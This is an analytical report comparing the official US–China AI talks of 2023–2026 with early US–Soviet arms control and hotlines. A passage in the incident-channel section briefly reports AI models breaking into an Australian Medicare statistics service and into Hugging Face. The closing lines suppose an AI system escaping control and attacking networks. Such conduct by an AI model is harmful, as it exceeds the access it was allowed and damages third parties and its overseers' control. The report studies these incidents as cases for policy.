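# The official US–China AI dialogues and the comparison with Cold War arms control

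## How did US–Soviet arms control begin?

US and Chinese officials have held talks on AI since 2023, and many analysts compare the talks with the beginnings of US–Soviet arms control. To judge that comparison, one needs to know what steps the United States and the Soviet Union took between 1946 and 1972, in what order, and what each step limited.

Arms control means agreed limits on the weapons that rival states build, test, deploy or use. For example, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 capped each side's defences against missiles. Confidence-building measures are steps, usually voluntary, that make rivals more transparent to each other without limiting what they build. One was the hotline of 1963, a direct link between the US and Soviet governments for use in a crisis, though governments formalised the concept only in 1975, at a European security conference in Helsinki. The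 distinction between arms control and confidence-building is not sharp. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats them as distinct but counts some limits on military readiness and operations as confidence-building.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Under the 1972 agreements, each side used its own satellites to count the other's missile launchers. Verification does not have to catch every violation. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that in 1958 John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, thought an imperfect system might be enough if it made cheating too risky for the Soviet Union. Parity is rough equality between two rivals in the capability under negotiation. The Soviet Union reached parity in intercontinental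 missiles only around 1970. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, an overview of the diplomatic record for 1958–60, notes that Soviet deployments lagged behind American ones until the late 1960s.

### Talks without agreements, 1946–1960

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. President Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to the United Nations with a plan to transfer all such weapons to an international authority and forbid every nation to build its own. The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected it. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, 2023), an essay calling for US–China talks on AI, lists the plan among proposals that failed because they asked leading states to give up sovereignty. In *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998), the historian Kai-Henrik Barth points to a dispute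 over what should come first. American negotiators wanted a working control system before any political agreement, while Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the bomb first. Talks continued in this way until 1957 without result.

Both sides then settled on a smaller goal, a ban on nuclear tests. Eisenhower insisted that scientists first agree on how to detect violations. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, objected that experts could not solve political problems, but gave way in May 1958. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that July and August with scientists from eight countries. Herbert Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, described it as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. The experts recommended a worldwide network of 170 to 180 control posts and judged that it could police a ban, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*. On 31 October,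 diplomats began negotiating a treaty.

The scientific agreement was fragile because the experts had seismic records from only one underground explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). The United States set off several more underground explosions in October 1958, and its seismologists concluded that small ones were much harder to detect than the experts had thought. According to the State Department summary, the network could reliably detect only explosions of 20 kilotons or more, whereas the experts had expected it to detect those as small as 5 kilotons.

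When Soviet, American and British scientists met again in late 1959, they disagreed along national lines about how to read the same data. Barth gives the two formulas they proposed for the seismic magnitude M of an explosion with a yield of Y kilotons:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For one kiloton log Y is zero, so the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. This small difference matters because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. By the American estimate, about 25,000 earthquakes a year would exceed the magnitude of a one-kiloton test, and monitors would have to distinguish the test from all of them. The final Soviet estimate was 3,000. American physicists also theorized that exploding a bomb in a large cavern could make its signal up to 300 times weaker, but Soviet physicists dismissed this as speculation. Each delegation's science matched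 its government's position, since the Soviet side wanted a ban without much inspection and the American side wanted inspectors on the ground.

### The surprise attack conference of 1958

A second Geneva conference, on preventing surprise attack, ran from 10 November to 18 December 1958 with five NATO and five Warsaw Pact states. The two sides came with different agendas. The Soviet delegation consisted of diplomats and generals under Vasily Kuznetsov, the first deputy foreign minister. According to translations in the CIA's *USSR Note on Surprise Attack Conference* (1958), the Soviet Foreign Ministry had told the US embassy that discussing surprise attack was useless without steps towards disarmament. Soviet radio complained that William Foster, who led the American delegation, spoke only about technical matters. Foster's team included the chemist George Kistiakowsky and was advised by the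 strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who wrote *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. But Defense Department officers also served on its staff, so the delegations differed less in their membership than in what they were allowed to discuss.

Washington had chosen the narrow agenda against advice. James Killian, the president's science adviser, had warned in July in *Letter From Killian to John Foster Dulles* that technical questions about surprise attack could not be separated from political and military ones. The State Department wanted to discuss limits on forces as well as inspection, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, would accept only inspection. Minshull (1958) reported in *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian* what officers had told him privately. The United States relied on a few types of weapon, chiefly bombers and missiles, and the officers feared that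 discussing limits would draw the country into accepting them. They thought the "technical success" of the test-detection talks had already forced it to suspend tests without an inspection system.

The delegations never agreed on an agenda, according to *Conference at Geneva* (1958), a report on the final day in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Kuznetsov accused the West of wanting control posts on Soviet soil for spying. The Soviet government offered aerial inspection, but only of limited zones until disarmament was well advanced, according to a Moscow broadcast in the CIA translations. One zone extended 800 kilometres either side of the line dividing Europe, and another covered part of the Soviet Far East and a corresponding part of the United States. Foster thought the inspection measures proposed for the European zone were obviously inadequate. He told Dulles in January 1959 that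 it would be useless to resume the talks on the "narrow technical-military ..." of his instructions, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among John Foster Dulles, Department of State Officials*. He still thought the talks had been worth holding because they had shown how highly Moscow valued secrecy, since hiding a missile base protected it about as well as armouring it.

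Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower that the scientists and military men in the group had come to feel that inspection was useful only together with limits on arms, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*. Inspection alone would expose American deployments and might still give no warning of a missile attack. The American experts now agreed with the Soviets that inspection and arms limits belonged together, but they did not accept the Soviet proposal to ban nuclear weapons completely and close foreign bases. The Joint Chiefs still disagreed with linking the two. Twining (1959), in *Memorandum From Twining to McElroy*, conveyed their view that a new study should examine limits on American readiness only to rebut them. The conference never reconvened.

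The test-ban talks came closer to a result. In early 1960 the United States proposed banning only tests above a certain seismic magnitude, and in March the Soviet Union agreed to discuss a threshold of 4.75. The two sides then argued over how long to refrain from smaller tests. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and two weeks later a summit in Paris between Eisenhower, Khrushchev and the British and French leaders collapsed. *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, a May 2024 essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, follows the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart in attributing the collapse to humiliation. On this account, Khrushchev was ready for better relations even after the plane was shot down, until Eisenhower publicly flaunted American spying.

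That may be right about Khrushchev, but a friendlier summit would not have settled the quarrel over small tests or ended Soviet resistance to controls, both of which the State Department summary lists beside the U-2. On 27 June the Soviet delegation walked out of a separate ten-nation disarmament conference. In *Letter From the Chairman of the U.S. Delegation*, Eaton (1960), the chief American delegate there, wrote that the two sides had never reached concrete negotiations.

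### The first agreements, 1963–1972

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two governments came close to war over the next thirteen days. Kissinger and Allison write that American intelligence estimated Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. Letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive.

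The Hotline Agreement followed in June 1963. It set up a teletype link between the two capitals but did not limit any weapons. According to CNAS, its purpose was to ensure that any war would start by decision, not by accident or misunderstanding. The Watch's *U.S., China seek direct military communications to ‘deconflict and de-escalate’* (2025) reports that Washington used the line during the 1967 Middle East war to explain fleet movements in the Mediterranean that Moscow might have taken for hostile.

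In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Barth argues that it left out underground tests because the two sides had not settled how to detect small ones. They also still disagreed about the number of on-site inspections, and the treaty provided for no inspectors. It reduced radioactive fallout, but testing continued underground and the US and Soviet arsenals kept growing.

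In June 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to forgo a race in missile defences. The argument was that a side able to shoot down most of the missiles fired in retaliation would have less to fear from striking first. The other side would then build more missiles to get through, and both would spend more without being safer. According to ChinaTalk, which cites the historian Hal Brands, Kosygin answered angrily that "defense is moral, aggression is immoral!" Soviet leaders did not yet accept that safety could depend on staying vulnerable, which was the premise of the treaty limits they agreed to five years later.

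An earlier confidence-building measure, the Accidents Measures Agreement of September 1971, required each government to guard its nuclear weapons against accidental or unauthorised use but did not limit their number. Each also promised to notify the other at once of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could risk war, and to announce in advance any missile test whose path would extend beyond its own territory towards the other country.

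The limits on strategic arsenals date from May 1972, when President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev met in Moscow. They concluded the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I, which had opened in 1969. Its two main parts were:

- **The ABM Treaty.** It restricted each side to two missile-defence sites with at most 100 interceptors each.
- **The Interim Agreement.** It capped launchers for long-range land-based and submarine-based missiles for five years. It did not cover bombers, or the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides went on adding warheads.

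At the same summit, the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. CNAS notes that it regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their warships and set up regular consultations, but did not limit how many ships either side could build.

### Two patterns and their exceptions

Later writers on AI draw two patterns from this record. One is that communication came first, since the hotline agreement preceded SALT I by nine years. This order does not show that the hotline made SALT possible, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty, itself a form of arms control, followed the hotline agreement by less than seven weeks. The two powers had even refrained from testing, with no treaty or inspection in place, from late 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961.

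The other pattern is that limits on strategic arsenals came only when the Soviet Union neared parity. Even then, ChinaTalk finds only "a little bit of real negotiation." The usual explanation is that a government that is behind does not want to freeze its inferiority, and one that is ahead sees little reason to give up its lead. The dates fit this explanation, but they also fit one based on vulnerability rather than parity. The Soviet Union was far behind in 1962 but could already have killed tens of millions of Americans. By 1969, in Kissinger's recollection, existing stockpiles were large enough to destroy mankind, and this forced a rethink. Parity and an inescapable threat of mutual destruction arrived at about the same time, so it is impossible to separate their effects using this case alone.

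The Antarctic Treaty fits neither pattern, since twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed it on 1 December 1959, almost three years before the missile crisis and long before parity. It bans military bases, manoeuvres and nuclear explosions on the continent, and lets each of those states send observers to inspect any station at any time. Less than a year earlier, the surprise attack conference had broken up with Moscow refusing to open its military sites. Moscow most likely accepted inspections in Antarctica because neither power kept forces there that inspectors could expose. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also came before SALT, and it mainly restrained countries that did not yet have the bomb. Washington and Moscow could agree early on limits that barely constrained them, but they did not agree to limit their own main arsenals until 1972.

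## What have the United States and China agreed in their AI talks?

By late 2026 both governments had publicly committed to holding talks on AI, keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and setting up a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. None of these commitments limits the AI systems that either country may build. Much of what people report about the talks comes from one side only, because each government publishes its own account of a meeting, or readout, which the other has not necessarily agreed to. If a point appears in both readouts, that is good evidence of a shared commitment; otherwise it may be only what one government hoped to hear.

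### Woodside and Geneva, 2023–2024

President Biden and President Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. Their only agreement on AI was to hold talks. Both leaders affirmed the need to bring together government experts to discuss the risks of advanced AI, according to the American readout of the meeting that followed, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024).

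In the days before the summit, the South China Morning Post cited unnamed sources who expected the presidents to pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but the presidents made no such pledge. Six months later, a State Department official was still urging China to match a 2022 American commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, according to *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

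The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology at the White House's National Security Council, led the American delegation with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, according to the Chinese readout translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs. RSIS described the participants as mid-level officials and noted that neither government expected tangible results.

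The two governments issued no joint statement, and their readouts share little except that officials exchanged views on AI risks and how to manage them. According to the Chinese account, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), carried on the government's website, both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities as well as risks and reaffirmed what the presidents had agreed in San Francisco. Watson reported no shared conclusion, only that the United States wanted to keep lines of communication open.

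The Americans also raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", though Watson gave no examples. The Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. The main restrictions are export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later wrote in Arab News that the meeting produced no significant results, but that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. He did not name those areas.

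China sent officials from its technology and economic agencies to Geneva, as well as diplomats. Watson's statement for the American side and the Chinese readout both list the foreign ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, the science ministry, the industry and information technology ministry, the internet regulator and the economic planning commission. Some later accounts claim that China sent only diplomats, perhaps because a diplomat responsible for relations with North America led its delegation, while technology officials led the American one. Neither government named the people whom the other Chinese agencies sent, so it is unclear from the lists whether any of them were technical specialists.

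### The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House statement quoted in *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

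China's official account also described human control over nuclear use as a commitment by both presidents. China had never said this before, according to *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), a report from the American public radio broadcaster NHPR. Chinese specialists have since treated the commitment as settled. In May 2026, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing proposed extending the existing consensus to Britain, France and Russia, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety China.

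According to Sullivan in Arab News, the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials were generally sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China would visibly depart from the Russian position by agreeing to it with Washington. Sullivan was describing his own side's success, but his timing fits the earlier events. Negotiations that long would have been under way by the Woodside summit, so the pledge the press expected there may not have been ready.

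Sullivan's timing also casts doubt on AI Safety China's description of the Lima agreement as a product of the Geneva dialogue. The negotiation was already about six months old when the delegations met in Geneva, so the meeting can at most have advanced it.

The commitment covers a single decision, and neither government defined "human control". This leaves several uses of AI open:

- **Warning systems.** Suppose that software wrongly identified a missile attack. A president would still decide whether to retaliate, but would have only minutes to do so and would be acting on a false alarm. The Lima sentence does not address this.
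- **Decision support.** Software could recommend targets or rank possible responses, provided that a person gave the final order.
- **Conventional weapons.** Autonomous drones and other non-nuclear weapons fall only under the second sentence, which rules nothing out.

The United States made a broader commitment in the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. It promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision on nuclear use, so the commitment covered some of the systems that feed into the decision. Sun thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He proposes that the two governments agree on specific red lines and more detailed ways to assess the risks.

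The export controls that drew a complaint in Geneva came up again in Lima. Xi criticised them in his opening remarks, and Sullivan said Biden's team was urging the incoming Trump administration to keep them, NHPR reported.

### The pause and the restart, 2024–2026

The United States and China held no second round of talks for more than two years after the Geneva meeting. Eight of those months passed before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, so the pause began under Biden. RSIS had warned in May 2024 that a new Trump administration might suspend the talks.

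After Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to set up a dialogue between the two governments. The United States had issued no similar statement when the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reviewed the summit. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, Trump's comments to reporters suggested that the leaders had discussed little on AI beyond shared safety standards. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they had not discussed export controls on chips.

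According to AI Safety China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted planned talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the visit and said they would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda. Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they began after about four months.

By then Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who also ran the trade negotiations, were in charge of the AI talks. Diplomats and technology officials had led the delegations in Geneva. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the change was practical because the trade teams already met often and had a stable channel. It predicted that the AI talks would turn towards trade-related questions such as export controls as a result. The arrangement gives the AI talks regular access to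 senior officials, but a breakdown over tariffs could disrupt them.

Bessent and He met in New York on Sunday 20 September. The report by China's state news agency, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI and gives no details. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The headline omits "under the trade consultation mechanism", although the two governments' first AI dialogue was in Geneva.

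*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. In China, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua and Cai Cuihong of Fudan had already called in May for ways to communicate about AI incidents, though neither speaks for the government.

Meanwhile, Trump publicly rejected new rules. On 24 September, before meeting Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to manage AI and keep it under human control, Roytburg reported.

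### The Washington summit and the incident channel

Xi's state visit ended on 25 September 2026, and each government then published its own list of results. Their wording on AI is nearly identical, which suggests that officials had negotiated it. Both lists include a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

The American and Chinese accounts differ slightly on the dialogue's name and the timing of its next exchange. The White House text, reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with the next exchange *by* November. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the exchange *in* November. "Super intelligence"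 usually means AI far more capable than people, but here it is only Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout, so the American account is the only source for that agreement.

The Chinese list also includes a plan for the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The plan is separate from the AI channel, and its description does not mention AI.

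Bessent described the incident channel as a direct way for either government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or how a government should respond to a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

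Two incidents from 2026 show why the threshold matters. In June, a model that OpenAI was training and testing entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. In the summer, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both incidents involved American models and non-Chinese targets. The published terms don't make clear whether Washington should have warned Beijing about either one. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

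The negotiators had postponed these details. A person involved on the Chinese side said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a social media account linked to Chinese state television. The post set out what remained to be settled about incidents:

- what counts as a major risk, and which behaviour by a model counts as a severe loss of control
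- which incidents a government must report, how soon, and with what information
- what happens if a government fails to report

It also called for more countries to have a say in AI governance. Bessent's November agenda also included incident alerts, but it added checks on advanced models before their release and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary of the September agreement mentions neither. Shared rules on pre-release checks may be the harder of the two to negotiate. Cai had written in May that China would not accept "being folded passively" into technology reviews that the United States defined alone, AI Safety China reported.

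### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. His description of it changed during the interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

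The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the second probably would not. Either would go well beyond the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons. But Bessent made these remarks in a television interview, not in a written statement. Xinhua's Russian-language report of the meeting, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), says Xi urged both countries to prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This general appeal was close to what he had said at the White House in September. On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. China has not confirmed the understanding and neither government has published a text, so it rests on one American official's report of a conversation.

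The dispute over chips continued alongside the talks. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the military understanding.

It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. In September, Bessent said that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks and an emergency line, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). The presidents discussed AI there, but this does not show that their officials held the planned session. The governments had announced no date for it by 17 November. A week later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the exchange only as scheduled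 for that month.

The status of the incident channel is also uncertain. On 10 November Bessent described it as still planned, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

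## Which parts of the comparison hold?

The US–China AI talks resemble Cold War communication agreements, such as the 1963 hotline, much more than the treaties that limited weapons. The resemblance weakens in a crisis, because Beijing has repeatedly ignored or refused American calls, while Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times.

### Rivals with shared interests

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison made the case for the comparison shortly before the Woodside summit of 2023. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, they argued that two powers racing to develop a dangerous technology can still find "islands of shared interests". The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to avoid a war that would destroy them and to keep other states and terrorists from getting the bomb. Kissinger and Allison considered the United States and China the only countries able to train the most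 advanced AI models, and expected them to find similar common ground.

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted some limits while each was still seeking superiority. Kissinger and Allison cite the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests and an informal understanding that neither country would interfere with the other's surveillance, presumably by satellite. This suggests that the United States and China may not have to reach a stalemate before they can agree on limits for AI.

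Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison thought the differences between AI and nuclear weapons were at least as significant as the similarities, partly because companies lead AI development and nobody can count software like missiles. They therefore did not think Cold War arms control could simply be copied. They proposed that Biden and Xi first talk privately, and that an advisory group of scientists from both countries inform later rounds.

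The shared interest that carries over most clearly is keeping dangerous technology from third parties, which was Bessent's stated aim for the talks in May 2026. Before the September summit, Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics by their value and the chance of progress. Chemical, biological and nuclear threats, non-state actors, and nuclear risk scored well on the two measures combined. But the seven former US officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other six, who came from AI safety work and unofficial talks, were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The poll suggests that shared interests are easier to find than to act on, but it is weak evidence because Kimmel recruited mostly from personal contacts.

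Chinese specialists draw on the same history. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, argues in *US and China should learn from the Cold War* that professional contacts helped the superpowers avoid nuclear war. He wants similar measures for AI, cyber operations and space. He also describes an old deadlock in US–China military talks, in which American officers want technical rules for close encounters between ships and aircraft, and Chinese officers reply that such encounters in Chinese waters should stop. The surprise attack conference of 1958 stalled over a similar disagreement.

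Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, applies the history to AI in *Beyond the AI Race*. So that neither government mistakes a malfunction for an attack, Xiao proposes small steps, such as joint exercises on system failures and talks on terminology. Some of this work already happens in Track II talks, the unofficial meetings of experts from both countries. The Tsinghua centre and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds since 2019, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

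Writing in ChinaTalk the week after the Geneva talks, Jordan Schneider found the Cold War less reassuring. He warned that humiliation can wreck diplomacy, as he thinks it did at the Paris summit of 1960. He raised the idea of offering China prestige, for example through high-level scientific exchanges, if it went along with export controls. Recent events support him only in part. China suspended military and climate talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. But Trump and Xi still met three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions in November 2026.

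Schneider also argues that the Cold War did not settle into a stable balance after the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union drew roughly level with the United States by about 1970, and in the 1980s American stealth aircraft and precision weapons eroded the Soviet advantage in conventional forces in Europe. He estimates that a new capability took about a decade to reach the battlefield during that period, whereas AI was producing new ones every few months in 2024. An agreement that listed particular AI capabilities would soon be out of date.

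He called it "absurd" to expect either country to restrain its own development before progress levelled off. He still thought the talks were worth having because they might make each side more transparent to the other, which is the usual purpose of a confidence-building measure.

### What kind of step was each meeting?

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the AI dialogue and the incident channel are not arms control because they do not restrain AI development, shift the balance of AI power, or include verification or enforcement. The lack of restraint is the decisive reason, since the pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 also had no agreed verification but did stop the tests.

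The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons is harder to classify, because a promise to keep the decision to use them in human hands could count as a limit on how a country uses AI. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that it was not a formal agreement. They write that neither government's restraint depended on the other's, since each had its own reasons to keep humans in control. The negotiation was about the timing and context of the announcement.

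The American record fits this account, since the United States had already made a broader promise on its own. It is less clear whether China's does. More than a year of negotiation seems long if China was giving nothing up, but it may only have been reluctant to break with Russia.

Sun Chenghao, writing in the Tsinghua collection, gives the sentence more weight, calling it a "clear red line", and suggests extending the principle to other strategic weapons with a strong deterrent effect. However, the sentence includes no way to tell whether either side has crossed the line and no consequence for crossing it. It is best described as a parallel declaration, in which two governments announce the same policy without exchanging commitments.

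The table matches each AI step to its nearest Cold War counterpart.

| AI step | Nearest counterpart | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Surprise attack conference, 1958 | The 1958 conference never reconvened, but the AI talks resumed after 28 months |
| Lima sentence, November 2024 | Promise to guard nuclear weapons against accidental or unauthorised use, 1971 | The 1971 promise was part of a signed agreement |
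| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Regular consultations under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | The navies had agreed rules to review; the AI dialogue has none |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Hotline of 1963 and duty to report nuclear incidents, 1971 | Neither government has published a duty to report or a definition of an incident |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI, November 2026 | None | It rests on one American official's account |

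No AI step corresponds to the Limited Test Ban Treaty or SALT I.

At the Geneva AI talks, as in 1958, the delegations' instructions may have mattered more than their membership. MacCarthy and Schonander say the talks achieved so little because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political officials. But more engineers on the Chinese side might not have helped if their government had still told them to protest against export controls.

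Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) credits international cooperation on AI with modest progress in reducing nuclear risks "outside of traditional arms control formats". Traditional arms control has weakened, and New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

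### Would an AI hotline work?

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024), published about three weeks after the Geneva talks, proposed combining two Cold War agreements. The 1963 hotline made communication faster. Before the hotline, the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its telegrams to a messenger, and Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin recalled praying that the man would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. The 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement specified events each side had to report.

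Ruhl's AI version could use a new communication line or an existing one. If an American drone lost contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, for example, the US military could tell its Chinese counterpart that the drone's actions were unintended. Ruhl also suggested that the governments announce major AI training runs and new AI-enabled military systems in advance, as the 1971 agreement required for some missile tests. The published terms of the 2026 incident channel cover warnings about incidents but do not mention advance notice.

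In September 2026, American and Chinese experts in a Track II dialogue warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Their proposals included a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

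A hotline also appeals to people who oppose any treaty on AI. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, published by a Washington think tank in May 2026, holds that the Cold War hotline was valuable because it kept adversaries in contact during crises, not because it produced treaties. It warns that talks can drift into limits that bind only the honest party, and gives two examples:

- **The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.** It limited battleship tonnage. Japan withdrew from the treaty system in 1934 and began building freely, while the other navies had spent years planning around the limits.
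- **The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.** The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

R Street blames both failures on weak verification and how little countries lose by defecting. Weak verification explains the Soviet case, but Japan left the naval treaty openly, and battleships are hard to hide. Japan's exit shows that a country can abandon a treaty even when everyone can check compliance. Neither failure is evidence against a hotline, because a hotline does not limit what either side builds.

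The more serious objection is that the United States and China already have hotlines, and China often does not answer. They agreed to a presidential hotline in 1998 and a defence telephone link in 2008. After US forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had entered American airspace in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin requested a secure call with his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call* (2023).

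China deliberately refused the US request for phone talks. A Chinese defence ministry spokesman said that the American action "did not create the due atmosphere" for dialogue (Mo, 2023, *China rejects US call for phone talks*). Beijing described the balloon as a civilian airship.

The balloon case fits a longer pattern that *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) traces back to 1999. That year American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days. In 2001 an American intelligence aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter, and the foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador. During Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, neither Austin nor General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, could reach his Chinese counterpart.

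Freeman and McFarland take their title from what they see as Beijing's view of hotlines. In that view, a hotline may encourage American forces to operate near China, just as a seatbelt may encourage a speeding driver. They add that Chinese officials below the top leadership cannot speak for the government until it has settled on a response, which may take days.

The defence link did work in the autumn of 2020, when China feared an American attack before the presidential election and Milley used the link to reassure his counterpart that none was coming. Chinese leaders seem to have wanted to know what the Americans intended in 2020, but to show anger in 2023. If so, Beijing might welcome a warning that an American AI system had escaped control and was attacking Chinese networks, but might refuse a call about an incident it had already blamed on Washington.

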